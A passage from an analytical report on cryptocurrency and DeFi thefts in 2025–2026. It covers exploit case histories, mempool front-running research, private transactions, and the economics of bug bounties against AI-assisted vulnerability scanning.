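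Binance could repair its own systems and was processing withdrawals of the main currencies again within two days, but it could not reverse the payments. The first funds left at about 4:20 p.m. New York time on 29 October, and stablecoin issuers began freezing stolen tokens at 5:14 p.m. In between, the thieves swapped $325 million in stablecoins for ether worth $285 million, accepting a 12% loss to hold a currency nobody could freeze. Issuers and exchanges eventually froze about $2.5 billion, and Binance covered the other $3.8 billion itself.

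Faulty code still causes large losses, but some of the largest in 2026 came from software other than smart contracts. Liquid, a payment network developed by Blockstream, gives people tokens that represent the bitcoin they deposit. In September a group found an error in Liquid's software that let them create tokens without depositing anything. They exchanged the tokens for about 4,000 of the network's 4,200 bitcoin, worth $320 million, according to Chainalysis' *How The $320M Exploit of Liquid Network Went Down* (2026). The group called themselves white hats and offered to return most of the money once Blockstream fixed the error. Within days Blockstream fixed it and received 85% of the bitcoin, but the group still held $47 million.

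That one flaw put more than twice as much money at risk as CertiK attributes to all code flaws in the first half of the year. Depending on the database, it counts as a loss of $320 million or $47 million. Because of this flaw and the Coldcard theft a month earlier, figures for smart contracts alone understate how much cryptocurrency users lose to faulty code.

### Old contracts and hidden code

Most well-known DeFi projects publish their source code, the version that people write and read. The blockchain needs only the bytecode, a compiled version for machines, so some developers keep the source private in the hope that thieves won't be able to understand the code. Programs called decompilers can turn bytecode back into something readable. The result is tedious for a person to read, but AI models can read it quickly.

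In June 2026 Chainalysis examined thefts from five projects whose vulnerable contracts had no published source code at the time, according to Crowdfund Insider's *AI Is Accelerating Discovery of DeFi and Smart Contract Attack Vectors*. Thieves took $36.7 million, including $26.2 million from Truebit, a project that lets blockchains pass heavy calculations to outside computers. An arithmetic error in Truebit's contract, which dated from 2021, let the attacker obtain new tokens for almost nothing and sell them back to the contract for ether. The same attacker had carried out a smaller theft days earlier.

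The timing of the Truebit theft is the only evidence that AI was involved. The contract survived for more than four years, partly because few people could read it, and was emptied just as AI models were becoming good at reading such code. Only two of the AI models in Cheng and colleagues' replay test could exploit the contract, so a thief in January 2026 would probably have needed considerable skill, a specially adapted agent or both. Five cases also do not show that thieves are turning to hidden code more than before. To show that, Chainalysis would need to compare them with earlier thefts and with the amount of money in such contracts.

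Hiding the source has a drawback for owners whether or not AI is involved. It discourages white hats, who have little reason to decompile a stranger's contract without the promise of a reward, while thieves can expect to profit if they succeed. Secrecy slows both attackers and defenders in finding vulnerabilities, but it may slow defenders more.

There is somewhat broader evidence that thieves are returning to old code. CertiK reports that a growing proportion of the contracts robbed through code flaws are more than a year old, and takes this as a sign that attackers are systematically revisiting old projects. Balancer, an exchange robbed in November 2025, had also run its contracts for years. NOMINIS (2026), a company that monitors cryptocurrency crime, thinks attackers increasingly treat dormant contracts that still hold money as dependable targets.

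According to Hacken, when a project moves to a new version, its developers remove the old contracts from the website and documentation. The contracts keep running, and some still hold money from users who never moved it. New audits, monitoring and bug bounties cover the new version. In the second quarter of 2026, thieves took about $4 million from old contracts of the privacy project Aztec, $2.1 million from Thetanuts and $1.34 million from Raydium. Raydium had turned off deposits to its old contracts on its website, but anyone could still send them requests directly. Nobody had reviewed the code of the Thetanuts vault since its original audit.

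These three thefts made up about 1% of the quarter's losses, so old contracts do not yet account for most of the money lost. They are relevant to unpatchable code because they show exit working badly in ordinary conditions. The developers had built replacements and faced no emergency, but some users still left their money in the old contracts.

A rising share of old targets is also what one would expect without AI. Suppose developers deploy the same number of contracts every year, and thieves choose among them at random. After n years, the share of targets more than a year old is

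(n − 1) / n

which is 50% after two years, 80% after five and 90% after ten. The population of contracts gets older, and the victims get older with it. This effect slows down, however. Between the fifth year and the sixth it adds only about three percentage points, so a sharp jump in a single year would need another explanation. CertiK's summary gives no percentages, and without them it is impossible to say which of these it has observed.

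### The dispute over AI's part

The most specific claim of AI use concerns the thefts from Drift and KelpDAO. In May, Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) reported that TRM Labs thinks the attackers appear to have used AI to select targets and design exploits. The main evidence made public is that the thefts were much more sophisticated than earlier ones. This is weak evidence, since a state that has robbed cryptocurrency companies for years could also have improved through practice. Even if TRM Labs is right, the AI would have helped the attackers deceive people and corrupt a verifier's data, not find errors in contracts that nobody can patch.

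In its own half-year report, TRM Labs explains the record number of hacks differently. It says incidents are rising "because the attack surface continues to expand", meaning that there are more projects, tokens and contracts to rob. This probably explains part of the increase, but TRM Labs' count rose from 83 to 207 in a year, and the number of targets worth robbing is unlikely to have more than doubled in that time.

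Blockaid predicted that AI-related exploits would increase in the coming months, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026). Roberts found no evidence that AI agents carried out the Binance theft, but thought its speed suggested that the thieves had used AI to improve their methods.

Hacken disagrees that the release of new AI models explains how often thefts occurred in the second quarter. It calls the link speculation and found that nobody had forensically attributed any exploit that quarter to AI. It does accept that attackers use AI to search deployed code for known kinds of flaw and to write attack scripts faster.

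Hacken is right that no theft has been confirmed as involving an AI-discovered flaw, but this is weak evidence that AI wasn't used. A blockchain records the transaction that carried out a theft, and that transaction looks the same whether a person or an AI model found the flaw. Investigators could therefore expect to confirm no cases even if AI had helped in most thefts. AI companies' customer usage records might settle some cases, but not those in which a thief ran an openly available model on private computers.

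Everyone in the dispute has something to gain from it. Chainalysis sells AI agents and a product for stopping attacks, TRM Labs sells tracing, and Blockaid sells protection against exploits, so all three benefit from fear of AI thieves. Hacken, which sells reviews, blames inadequate review, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. These interests don't make the companies' figures wrong, but they are a reason to prefer tests that outsiders can repeat. Several such tests are possible, and some of the data for them already exists.

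The simplest measure is the number of thefts through flawed code. If AI has made flaws easier to find, this number should have risen, and it appears to have done so. CertiK counted 345 incidents of all kinds in the first half of 2025 and 344 in the first half of 2026, but phishing fell sharply between the two periods. Without phishing, the number rose from 213 to 281, or by 32%. TRM Labs' count rose by 149%. Neither increase is likely to be due to chance.

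Some of the rise may come from better counting. Blockaid verified about 3.4 times as many incidents in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025, which implies only about 62 in 2025. CertiK counted 345 in the first half of 2025. CertiK uses a wider definition, but Blockaid must still have missed many incidents that year, so the "record" it reported for 2026 partly reflects its improvement at finding them. Security companies use AI too, and a company that uses it to watch more contracts will find more small thefts.

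A real rise could also come from developers using AI to write code. Hacken thinks AI-written code is probably common in deployed projects, though nobody has a reliable figure. If developers deploy more carelessly written code, thieves will find more flaws even without AI. The age of the robbed contracts would help to separate the two explanations, because AI-written flaws can exist only in recent contracts, while thieves can use AI to search contracts of any age.

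The fairest comparison is between contracts of the same age in different years. If AI has raised the risk of theft, a five-year-old contract holding $1 million should be more likely to be robbed in 2026 than a similar five-year-old contract was in 2024. The time from deployment to attack cannot show this by itself, because it is known only for robbed contracts. A contract deployed in 2025 and robbed by the end of 2026 must have been attacked within two years, while one deployed in 2018 could have gone eight years before an attack, so the longest delays on record will grow over time regardless of AI.

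Most of the data for such a comparison is public. The blockchain records when each contract went live and how much it held, and DeFiHackLabs lists hundreds of thefts. Gervais and Zhou have already worked out how long the flaw had been open in 19 cases. Collecting the contracts that nobody robbed is the laborious part, but any calculation of risk needs them, and the companies' reports leave them out.

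Attacks on smaller targets would be another sign, since cheap searches make contracts that hold little money worth attacking. The evidence is mixed. CertiK's *2024 Q2H1 Hack3d Report* (2024) gives a median loss of $230,784 for the first half of 2024. The median fell to $103,996 for 2025, according to CertiK's *2025 Skynet Hack3D Web3 Security Report* (2025), but rose to $138,703 in the first half of 2026, when AI models were much better. These medians cover every kind of crime, including phishing, and they move with the price of cryptocurrency. A median for code flaws alone, measured in tokens instead of dollars, would be more informative.

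The databases may also miss the small thefts, where AI's effect would show up first. The thief who exploited one of the flaws from Xiao and colleagues' scan took only about $1,000. News outlets rarely report thefts that small and victims rarely complain about them publicly, so most counts probably miss them, and even thousands of them would barely change the total dollar losses for a year.

Finally, if thieves have automated tools, we would expect them to rob several contracts that share a flaw in quick succession. Zhou and colleagues describe a case from before capable AI. On 19 May 2021 an attacker took $45 million from PancakeBunny, a DeFi investment project on Binance Smart Chain. Other developers had copied its code, and over the next two weeks attackers robbed three of the copies in much the same way. Because the attacks were spread over 15 days, Zhou and colleagues concluded that attackers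 did not yet have tools to scan for similar contracts and repeat the attack. If a widely copied project were robbed today and its copies went untouched for two weeks, that would be evidence against the more alarming accounts of what thieves can do.

Faster copying would not by itself show that AI was involved. Zhou and colleagues found 31 vulnerable contracts whose bytecode exactly matched that of an earlier victim, using a simple comparison that any thief could run. People can also copy an attack by hand within hours, as they did at the Nomad bridge in 2022. AI should matter more where two contracts share a mistake but not the code, because seeing the resemblance requires some understanding of what each contract does. A reasonable first step would be to group the thefts in DeFiHackLabs by the underlying mistake and compare the gaps between them before and after 2025.

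## Measurements of competition over pending transactions

Thieves can also copy an attack before it has succeeded. A transaction sent in the ordinary way spends several seconds in Ethereum's mempool, where anyone can test it on a private copy of the ledger. If the test shows $1 million leaving a contract, whoever ran it has found a flaw in the contract and a working attack on it. They can take the money without understanding the flaw if they get their own version of the transaction recorded first.

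A white hat's transaction can also be copied, because a rescue looks just like a theft until someone returns the money. Finding a flaw may take a person weeks or an AI agent an hour, but a program can copy the resulting transaction in well under a second.

### Bidding to be first

Miners assembled Ethereum's blocks until validators replaced them in September 2022. Miners usually put the transactions with the highest fees first, so traders who wanted the same opportunity bid against each other by raising the fees on their pending transactions.

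The ledger records only the transactions that end up in a block, so it shows almost none of this bidding. To observe it for *Flash Boys 2.0*, Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019) had to write their own monitoring software, which they ran at six locations for nine months. They collected about 708 million observations of trading bots. Most of the trades they studied were simple arbitrage, in which a bot buys a token at one price and sells it at a higher one within a single transaction.

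In one auction in November 2018, two bots competed to fill an order that mistakenly offered about ten times the market price for an obscure token. Filling it would gain $267. Each bot sent a transaction and then kept replacing it with one that offered a higher fee, and together they made 85 bids in under 14 seconds. The miner used a bid from 4.9 seconds into the auction, so the winner paid about $5. The loser paid roughly $1.50 for a failed attempt. Both bots kept bidding after the auction was over, presumably because they had not detected that it had ended. At the last price offered, the winner's fee would have been about $339, more than the trade was worth.

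Daian and colleagues estimated that the bots made at least $6 million in revenue from such trades. Competition was still mild, with only one bidder for most opportunities and the median winner keeping 65% of the revenue.

### The "Dark Forest" rescue

Arbitrage bots look for particular kinds of trade, but by 2020 Ethereum developers had begun to suspect that other bots would copy any profitable transaction. In *Ethereum is a Dark Forest*, Robinson and Konstantopoulos (2020) describe how they found out that such bots existed.

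Robinson, who worked at the investment firm Paradigm, saw a question in a support channel for Uniswap, an exchange run by smart contracts. A user had accidentally sent tokens to one of the exchange's contracts and wanted them back. Robinson realized that anyone could withdraw the tokens from the contract. They were worth about $12,000 and had been there for about eight hours.

A plain request would have revealed the money to every bot watching the mempool, so Konstantopoulos and several other engineers helped to disguise the rescue by splitting it into two transactions that had to go into the same block. The service they used to send transactions kept rejecting the second one. According to the account on Paradigm's site, they became careless under time pressure and let the second transaction slip into a later block. An unknown bot took the money seconds after that transaction entered the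 mempool.

The rescuers blamed their own haste as well as the bot, and one case is little evidence of how often this happens. It does show two kinds of secrecy that are easy to confuse, since the mistake went unnoticed all day in public view but the attempt to correct it lasted only seconds once it was public.

### How many attacks a bot could copy

Qin, Livshits and colleagues (2023), in *The Blockchain Imitation Game*, measured how much a general copying program could have earned. They tested theirs on every transaction recorded on Ethereum and Binance Smart Chain between August 2021 and July 2022, about 2.8 billion. The program, which uses no prior knowledge of the transactions it copies or the contracts involved, would have made $149 million on Ethereum and $43 million on Binance Smart Chain.

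A simpler program that only replaced the sender's address with its own would have made about $14 million and $13 million. Many traders had protected their transactions against this kind of copying, but the better program got past the protection. It took an average of 0.07 seconds to copy a transaction, when Ethereum's blocks were about 13 seconds apart.

The program could have copied 35 known attacks in time, 13 on Ethereum and 22 on Binance Smart Chain. Qin and colleagues value all 35 at $73.74 million in their introduction, but in their detailed results they give that figure for the Ethereum attacks alone and add $22.39 million for the others. The detailed figures are more likely to be right, which would make the total about $96 million.

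Some of that money was being returned to its owners. Of the 29 Ethereum transactions behind those 13 attacks, 17 came from thieves and 12 from people who described themselves as white hats. The program would have copied both kinds, since it can't tell them apart.

The program also found five unreported flaws that nobody had been looking for, through which thieves could have taken $31.5 million during the year. It found them by detecting that it could divert the money from ordinary users' transactions. Qin and colleagues tried to warn the developers but could not identify anyone behind the contracts, which by then held nothing worth stealing.

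These totals are an upper limit because Qin and colleagues assumed that the copier could decide the order of transactions in a block and see all of them, including those sent privately. Someone watching the mempool would have missed many transactions. White hats, for example, had apparently sent 10 of their 12 privately.

*Your Exploit is Mine* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that copies attacks on behalf of defenders. When it detects an attack in the mempool, it tries to take the money first so that the defenders can return it. In 54 of the 62 Ethereum attacks it was tested on, mostly from 2021 and 2022, it intercepted everything the thief would have taken. A general front-running bot succeeded in only 12, because most of the thieves had built in some protection against copying.

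The result assumes that defenders see the attack while it is pending and that thieves don't invent new defenses. The first assumption was already failing when Zhang and colleagues published, and they expected the second to fail eventually.

### Private routes

Private sending began in August 2020, when the mining company SparkPool offered to include transactions in blocks without broadcasting them first. White hats were early users. A rescue at the DeFi project Lien succeeded because SparkPool kept the transaction private. *Frontrunner Jones and the Raiders of the Dark Forest* (2021) points out that the rescuers had to trust SparkPool not to take the money itself.

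Thieves soon began using private services too. Zhou and colleagues found that the first attack sent through Flashbots, the best-known private service, took place on 12 July 2021. By the end of April 2022, there had been at least 18 such attacks.

In *Demystifying Private Transactions and Their Impact in PoW and PoS Ethereum*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared two 15.5-month periods, one before and one after Ethereum's switch from miners to validators. They counted a transaction as private if it appeared in a block and no node in a worldwide monitoring network had seen it pending. Thieves used private transactions in 20 of 189 attacks (11%) in the first period and in 35 of 85 (41%) in the second, which ended in December 2023.

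The percentage overstates how fast thieves adopted private routes. The number of attacks with private transactions rose by 15, while the number without them fell from 169 to 50. Most of the change in the ratio therefore came from the decline in public attacks, which could have many causes.

*BackRunner* (Shou, Ke and colleagues, 2024) reports a much higher share of hidden transactions. It covers 158 transactions from 54 attacks between January 2023 and May 2024 that each cost victims at least $100,000. Only 17 of the transactions, or 11%, were publicly visible before they were recorded. The two studies count different things, and thieves after large sums probably take more care to hide. Some of Shou's colleagues also work for security companies, and the paper proposes an alternative to front-running, so the team had a reason to emphasize front-running's weakness. Still, both studies found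 that defenders who watch only the mempool miss a large share of attacks.

If Zhang and colleagues' program had the same success rate on the attacks in this later sample, it would have stopped

0.87 × 17/158 = 9%

of the transactions. Even a perfect program would have stopped only 11%. Real bots intercepted 18 of the 158, saving less than $31.5 million, or 8.7% of the losses. (That is one more than the number visible, so either one of the counts is slightly off or a bot learned of an attack some other way.)

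There seems to be no similar count of thefts for 2025 or 2026. Recent studies look instead at sandwich attacks, in which a bot trades just before and just after someone else's trade and profits from moving the price against them. *Sandwiched and Silent* (Mancino and Rezzoli, 2025) reports 2,932 confirmed attacks in November and December 2024 on trades sent through private channels meant to hide them from bots. The victims lost $409,236, or about $131 per private transaction.

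*No Place to Hide* (2026) explains some of the leaks. Some private services auction the right to trade immediately after a customer's transaction and reveal details of it to the bidders. Private transactions can also become public when the network replaces a recent block. The study identified 2,875 private transactions exposed in this way, which led to 2,576 additional sandwich attacks. A private transaction sent by a thief or a white hat could be exposed in the same way, although nobody appears to have measured how often that happens.

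The Ethereum figures shouldn't be applied to blockchains that handle pending transactions differently. Solana has no public mempool and forwards transactions to the operators who will add the next blocks. On Base and Arbitrum, two networks built on top of Ethereum, only one central operator sees a transaction before it is recorded. A white hat there is less likely to lose a rescue to a stranger's bot, but has little chance of catching a thief's transaction while it is pending.

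### The interval before an attack

Defenders may have more time to respond than a transaction spends in the mempool, because many attackers publicly deploy an attack contract first and use it in a later transaction. Zhou and colleagues found an interval between these two steps in 103 attacks, or 56% of their sample. For attacks on the financial design of a project, the interval averaged about an hour. The longest, before a theft from Formation.Fi, lasted about 25 days.

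During that time, anyone can read the compiled form of the thief's contract on the ledger. In 2022, Zhou and colleagues knew of no tool that could work out such a contract's purpose quickly enough to help. They suggested that this was why thieves had not bothered to combine the two steps.

Shou and colleagues found that in 50 of their 54 attacks, the thief's contract was on the ledger at least a second before it was used. This does not show that the interval has become more common, because a second is a far weaker standard than an hour. They estimated that a perfect tool could have rescued more than $115 million from those 50 attacks. They report that their own tool, which is far from perfect, helped to rescue $11.2 million in 28 incidents over two months in real use. That total includes cases in which the tool acted only after a first attack, to protect the remaining funds.

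AI could plausibly help defenders more here than in the mempool. A language model is far too slow to compete with a program that copies a transaction in 0.07 seconds. But Xiao and colleagues gave their agents at most an hour to find a flaw and exploit it, and reading a thief's finished contract should be easier than finding the flaw from scratch. The intervals vary a lot around the average, though, and many must have been much shorter than an hour. Thieves can also eliminate the interval by deploying and using the contract in one transaction, and they will have a reason to do so as soon as defenders start using that time to respond.

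### Attacks that anyone can repeat

A private route hides an attack transaction only until it enters the ledger. After that, anyone can study the transaction at leisure and try the same attack if the contract still holds money and nobody can patch or pause it.

The theft from the Nomad bridge in August 2022 is the best-known example of copying an exploit. After the first transactions succeeded, people who did not understand the flaw took tokens by repeating those transactions with their own addresses filled in. Some of them were white hats, who later returned what they had taken. Being first mattered less than usual because the early transactions left many tokens in the bridge.

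The first attacker sometimes takes very little. Shou and colleagues describe a project called INS20, where the initial attack took $2,000 and later ones took more than $692,000. A first attack can also reveal the same flaw in other contracts. According to Shou and colleagues, the 2023 attacks related to the exchange Curve began with a loss of $11 million, and later attacks on similar contracts took more than $60 million.

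*GenDetect* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 750 DeFi attacks that caused about $2 billion in losses over three years repeated an attack that was already public. More than 37% of the original attacks had between two and ten imitations. In February 2024, for instance, a thief exploited a contract for the MINER token that miscounted balances when someone transferred tokens to themselves. Thieves were still exploiting nearly identical mistakes in other contracts well into 2025.

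Cai and colleagues identify imitations by how similar the steps of two attacks are. Some of the similarity must be coincidence, since developers repeat the same mistakes and two thieves can find them independently. Coincidence is especially likely when the attacks are a year apart, while a repetition within hours is much better evidence of copying. The distinction hardly matters to the owners of an unpatchable contract, who should assume after a theft from a similar contract that people are looking for theirs.

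Cai and colleagues' detection program also found 56 attacks that nobody had reported. Together they involved a little over $1.5 million, an average of about $27,000 each. This supports the suspicion that published records of thefts omit many small ones.

### Who ends up with the money

When a bot intercepts a theft, its operator holds the stolen money and decides what to do with it. At Punk Protocol, a bot that was only looking for profitable transactions happened to copy an attack, and its operator returned the money. Fortune (2023) reported that the operator known as c0ffeebabe.eth returned $5.4 million intercepted during the Curve attacks. But some interceptors keep the money, which leaves its owners no better off than if the original attack had succeeded. Shou and colleagues date the first well-known case of someone front-running an attack for their own gain to December 2022, at a project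 called AES.

Whoever assembles the block may also decide what happens to the money. In early 2026, an attacker tried to take about $4.13 million from Makina Finance. Only one AI model in Cheng and colleagues' replay test had managed to exploit this flaw, yet the attacker exposed the transaction by sending it through the public mempool. According to the exchange MEXC, a block builder acted first and redirected most of the money to addresses it controlled. The attack failed, but Makina's users then depended on the builder's willingness to return the money.

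Robinson and Konstantopoulos predicted something like this in 2020, warning that miners would one day take such opportunities themselves instead of leaving them to bots. The case also shows that finding a difficult flaw and profiting from it are separate skills. AI may give many more people the skill to find such flaws but not the skill to profit from them, which would benefit experienced bot operators as well as thieves.

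Even an interceptor who intends to return the money may have little left. In September 2023, Shou and colleagues placed $3,000 in a deliberately flawed contract on Binance Smart Chain and attacked it publicly. At least six bots tried to get ahead of them, making 189 bids in less than 600 milliseconds and raising the fee 6,000-fold. The fee took more than 80% of the money, leaving less than $500.

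That was one staged attack on a small sum, but the same effect appears to a lesser degree in real attacks. In the 17 that were publicly visible, more than 30% of the intercepted money went to fees and payments to block builders. If the $31.5 million that bots saved includes those costs, owners could have received at most about $22 million, or 6% of all losses in the sample, and only if all interceptors returned everything they had left.

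A thief with no rivals pays almost nothing for a place in the block. In Lyu and colleagues' second period, the average attack brought in $8.64 million, and the thief paid the block's creator less than 0.1 ether extra. The price rises when someone else is after the same money, as would happen if a thief and a white hat ran the same new AI model and found the same flaw on the same night. Each could submit a single sealed bid through a private service such as Flashbots, without knowing whether anyone else was bidding. Having found the flaw an hour earlier would not help if the other party's transaction went first.

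The thief has an advantage in that auction that faster searching does not remove. Someone stealing $1 million can offer $900,000 for first place and still make $100,000. To outbid the thief, the white hat would have to offer more than $900,000 of the owners' money, leaving less than $100,000 to give back.

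## Bounty payouts and the cost of searching

A white hat who reports a flaw privately does not have to outbid anyone for a place in a block. If the project can fix the flaw or move the money, the owners keep nearly all of it and the finder collects a bounty. Thieves may still have an advantage earlier, when people decide which contracts are worth searching. The size of that advantage depends on how large the bounties are and how much a search costs.

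### How projects price a flaw

Ordinary software companies usually set bounties by severity rating. In early 2021, *A DeFi Security Standard*, by Immunefi, which runs bounty programs for cryptocurrency projects, proposed that DeFi projects instead tie the reward for critical (most severe) flaws to the money they endanger. Immunefi suggested starting at 10%, so a flaw that endangers $10 million would earn up to $1 million, regardless of the finder's effort. Immunefi compares this to marine salvage law, which rewards people according to the value of the property they save.

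Many projects also cap the bounty. One program on Immunefi pays 10% of the funds affected, with a maximum of $50,000 and a minimum of $10,000. The cap takes effect when a flaw endangers more than $500,000, so the finder of one that endangers $5 million would receive 1% of that amount. The minimum gives finders less reason to delay a report, since they get at least $10,000 however little the contract holds when they report.

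Wormhole, which carries messages and tokens between blockchains, has a more complicated formula. Immunefi's *Wormhole* (2022), a page of terms last updated in November 2026, caps rewards at $1 million. For some flaws the reward also cannot exceed 10% of what a thief could extract in 24 hours, because Wormhole limits how fast money can leave. A flaw that would lock funds forever earns at most the lower of $250,000 and 1% of the funds' value. A lock counts as permanent only if the contract cannot be upgraded, so the lowest of these limits applies to damage in code that nobody can patch.

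Some projects do not have 10% of their users' deposits to spend. Immunefi suggests they create new tokens for the finder, build a fund from an extra fee, or ask users to approve a payment from the contract in advance. An immutable contract can pay a finder from its own balance only if its developers included a way to do so before deployment.

### What the programs have paid

Projects paid $107.3 million for critical flaws between January 2021 and February 2026, according to Immunefi's count of 593 programs. The median payment was $20,000, but a few very large awards raised the mean to $114,355, including $10 million from Wormhole and $6 million from Aurora, both in 2022. Those two payments together make up 15% of the total. An older count in The Block covers just over 3,000 paid reports of every severity. Critical reports made up 21% of them and received 87.8% of the money.

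Wormhole paid its $10 million bounty for a report of much the same mistake that destroyed Parity's wallet library. An earlier bug fix had undone a set-up step, which would have let an attacker delete the code behind the bridge. PortSwigger's *Critical security flaw patched on the same day it was submitted* reports that the contract held $736 million at the time. An attacker could have locked up this money but not taken it directly. Under Wormhole's current terms, the same bug report would earn at most $250,000, one fortieth of the original award.

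Aurora is an Ethereum-compatible network built on the NEAR blockchain. In April 2022 a white hat known as pwning.eth found a way to create unlimited artificial ether on Aurora. Immunefi's *Aurora Inflation Spend Bugfix Review* puts the funds at risk at 70,000 ether and $200 million in other assets. Aurora Labs' *Aurora Mitigates Its Inflation Vulnerability* values the ether at about $204 million and gives no figure for the other assets. Two months later an anonymous white hat found an error in Aurora's withdrawals and received $1 million in Aurora's own tokens, spread over a year. Immunefi's *Aurora Withdrawal Logic Error Bugfix Review* describes the error.

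| Award | Funds at risk | Share paid |
|---|---|---|
| Wormhole, February 2022: $10 million | $736 million | 1.4% |
| Aurora, April 2022: $6 million | $204 million to $404 million | 1.5% to 2.9% |
| Aurora, June 2022: $1 million | $62.9 million | 1.6% |

All three awards were far below 10%, and the typical award may be too. Immunefi puts the median theft in 2024 and 2025 at $2.2 million, so the median bounty for a critical flaw is about 0.9% of the median theft. This comparison is rough because the reported flaws may have endangered less money than the exploited ones. In all three cases the developers could fix the flaw within days. The developers of an immutable contract could not fix it, so they would be paying only for a warning.

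Bounty payments seem to be rising. Security Alliance's *Inside Immunefi’s Highest-Paying Bug Bounties of 2025* (2026) reports close to $11 million in payments for critical flaws in 2025, or about $0.9 million a month. In July 2026, researchers received $2.32 million and the number of paid reports rose 18%, according to The Block's *Crypto lost $110 million to hacks in July* (2026). The July figure appears to include less serious flaws, and one large award could account for much of it.

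### The break-even model

Gervais and Zhou, whose A1 agent reproduced 26 of 36 past thefts, also built a simple model of who can afford to search. Let ρ be the share of contracts with an exploitable flaw, p the chance that a searcher gets to the flaw first, V the money at risk, k the share of it the finder keeps, and c the cost of one scan. The expected gain from a scan is

ρ × p × V × k − c

and the searcher breaks even when

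V = c / (ρ × p × k)

Gervais and Zhou assume that one contract in a thousand is flawed and that a scan costs $3. A thief and a white hat use the same tool, so each has an even chance of being first. The thief keeps everything, and the white hat receives a 10% bounty. The thresholds are then

3 / (0.001 × 0.5 × 1) = $6,000 for the thief

3 / (0.001 × 0.5 × 0.1) = $60,000 for the white hat

The tenfold gap comes entirely from k. Both sides face the same cost, rate of flaws and chance of winning, so dividing one threshold by the other leaves 1/0.1 = 10.

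The $3 figure is probably too low. Gervais and Zhou describe it as the 95th percentile of the cost of running o3-pro, but they also report an average cost of $3.59 per run, and a 95th percentile is almost never below the average. They may have used the $3 they add for infrastructure elsewhere in the paper. A cost of $3.59 raises the thresholds to $7,180 and $71,800.

The model also assumes that a scan always finds the flaw if there is one. Suppose instead that each side finds it 54% of the time, as o3-pro did in the replay tests, and that the two searches are independent. The chance of being first is then

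0.54 × (1 − 0.54/2) = 39%

and the thief's threshold is about $9,100. None of these corrections changes the ratio between the two sides.

Gervais and Zhou expect the gap between attackers and defenders to widen as each side reinvests what it earns. A $100,000 theft would pay for 33,000 more scans, while the $10,000 bounty for the same flaw would pay for 3,300. They conclude that defensive scanning could become economically unsustainable unless bounties approach the full value at risk or defenders' costs fall tenfold. Their conclusion assumes that white hats have no other source of money, but security companies and AI developers already pay for large searches.

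### Who keeps how much

Real bounties make the white hat's position look worse in one way and better in another. At Wormhole's 1.4%, the contract would have to hold about $513,000 before a scan paid for itself. But a white hat cares about the size of the bounty and not its share of the funds, and at $3.59 a scan any bounty above $7,180 is enough. The median critical bounty brings in an average of

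0.001 × 0.5 × 20,000 = $10

per scan, nearly three times the cost. With a $10,000 minimum, it pays to scan even a nearly empty contract, provided it belongs to a program. Most of the difficulty is with contracts that have no bounty, such as the two flawed ones that Xiao and colleagues found, since no reduction in cost makes it profitable to search for a reward of zero.

Competition is a more serious problem for white hats. If n equally fast searchers examine the same contract, each has a 1/n chance of being first. A $20,000 bounty covers the costs of only five searchers, while a flaw worth $2.2 million to thieves would cover the costs of about 600. If anyone could join the search, white hats would drop out long before thieves did. More thieves would mean less profit for each, but the owners would be no safer, because they lose their money whichever thief finds the flaw first.

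The defender in the model is a bounty hunter, but an owner searching its own contract protects the whole balance, so k is 1, as it is for a thief. The owner can also search before deployment, when nobody else is competing, so p is also 1 and the threshold falls to $3,590. A theft may also cost a project more than the stolen money. Immunefi reports that the median hacked project's token lost 61% of its value over the six months after the hack, though some of that drop may reflect the wider market.

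Once an immutable contract is running, k depends on whether the owner can act on the discovery. If an exit works half the time, k is 0.5. If it works one time in ten, k is 0.1, and the owner gains no more from a search than a bounty hunter paid 10%. The owner may also be thousands of depositors, each with a small share of the balance and little reason to pay for a search that mostly benefits the others.

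Immunefi argues that laundering fees, frozen assets and the risk of prison reduce the value of stolen money so much that a legal bounty of 10% becomes tempting. The two are equal only if a thief expects to lose 90% of the takings. Issuers and exchanges froze about 40% of the takings in the Binance theft, which was one of the most closely watched thefts ever. Someone who takes $20,000 from an obscure contract probably faces much less pursuit, and a group working for a government has little reason to fear prosecution. This loss of value must vary a lot between thieves, and some people who could steal presumably choose the bounty.

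The same formula gives a threshold for each kind of searcher, assuming that a scan costs $3.59 and that one contract in a thousand is flawed.

| Searcher | Share kept | Chance of being first | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, before deployment | 100% | 100% | $3,590 |
| Thief | 100% | 50% | $7,180 |
| Thief who loses 40% to freezing | 60% | 50% | about $12,000 |
| Owner of an immutable contract, exit works half the time | 50% | 50% | $14,360 |
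| White hat on a 10% bounty | 10% | 50% | $71,800 |
| White hat on a 1.4% bounty | 1.4% | 50% | about $513,000 |

Gervais and Zhou's conclusion therefore holds for independent white hats, but not for owners who search before deployment. An AI search is cheap enough that almost any developer with users' money at stake should run one. Contracts that are already deployed, with no bounty and nobody responsible for them, are in the worst position.

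Cheaper AI lowers every threshold but doesn't change the ratios between them. At the $1.22 per contract that Xiao and colleagues paid, a thief needs $2,440 at risk to justify a scan, and a white hat earning a 10% bounty needs $24,400. The ratio matters less as both numbers shrink. At $3 a scan, only a thief would bother with a contract holding $30,000. At three cents, the thresholds are $60 and $600, and both would scan it. The danger is in the range of prices where only the thief has reason to scan, which for a contract holding $3,000 is between 15 cents and $1.50.

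The assumed rate of flaws may be too low for the contracts that white hats usually examine. Immunefi says that about half of its active programs receive at least one valid critical report in any year, and that 93.9% of those running for five years or more have received one. These figures are not rates per contract, because a program can cover many contracts and its developers keep adding code. Still, if one contract in a hundred were flawed, every threshold in the table would fall by a factor of ten.

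So far, white hats may be finding a greater number of serious flaws than thieves. Immunefi counts about 1,238 critical flaws reported through bounty platforms and about 320 exploited by thieves, a ratio of nearly four to one. But Immunefi profits from bounties, and its count of thefts looks low, since it covers several years and CertiK found 204 thefts through flawed code in the first half of 2026 alone. Nearly all of the reports also date from before the strongest AI models, so the ratio is weak evidence of what happens when both sides have them.

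### Starting late

A search also has to finish before someone else steals the contract's funds. To estimate the effect of a late start, Gervais and Zhou randomly paired A1's running times with the intervals before 19 past thefts, 100,000 times for each AI model. They report that the chance of finishing in time fell from 86–89% for an immediate search to 6–21% for one that started a week late.

In the published comparison, only the 6–21% range allows for A1 failing to find a working attack. If both ranges include the chance of failure, the fall is from 14–47% to 6–21%. If neither does, o3-pro's chance of finishing in time falls from 86% to about 39%. A week's delay therefore reduces a defender's chance of success by somewhat more than half, which is a large drop but smaller than the one in the published comparison.

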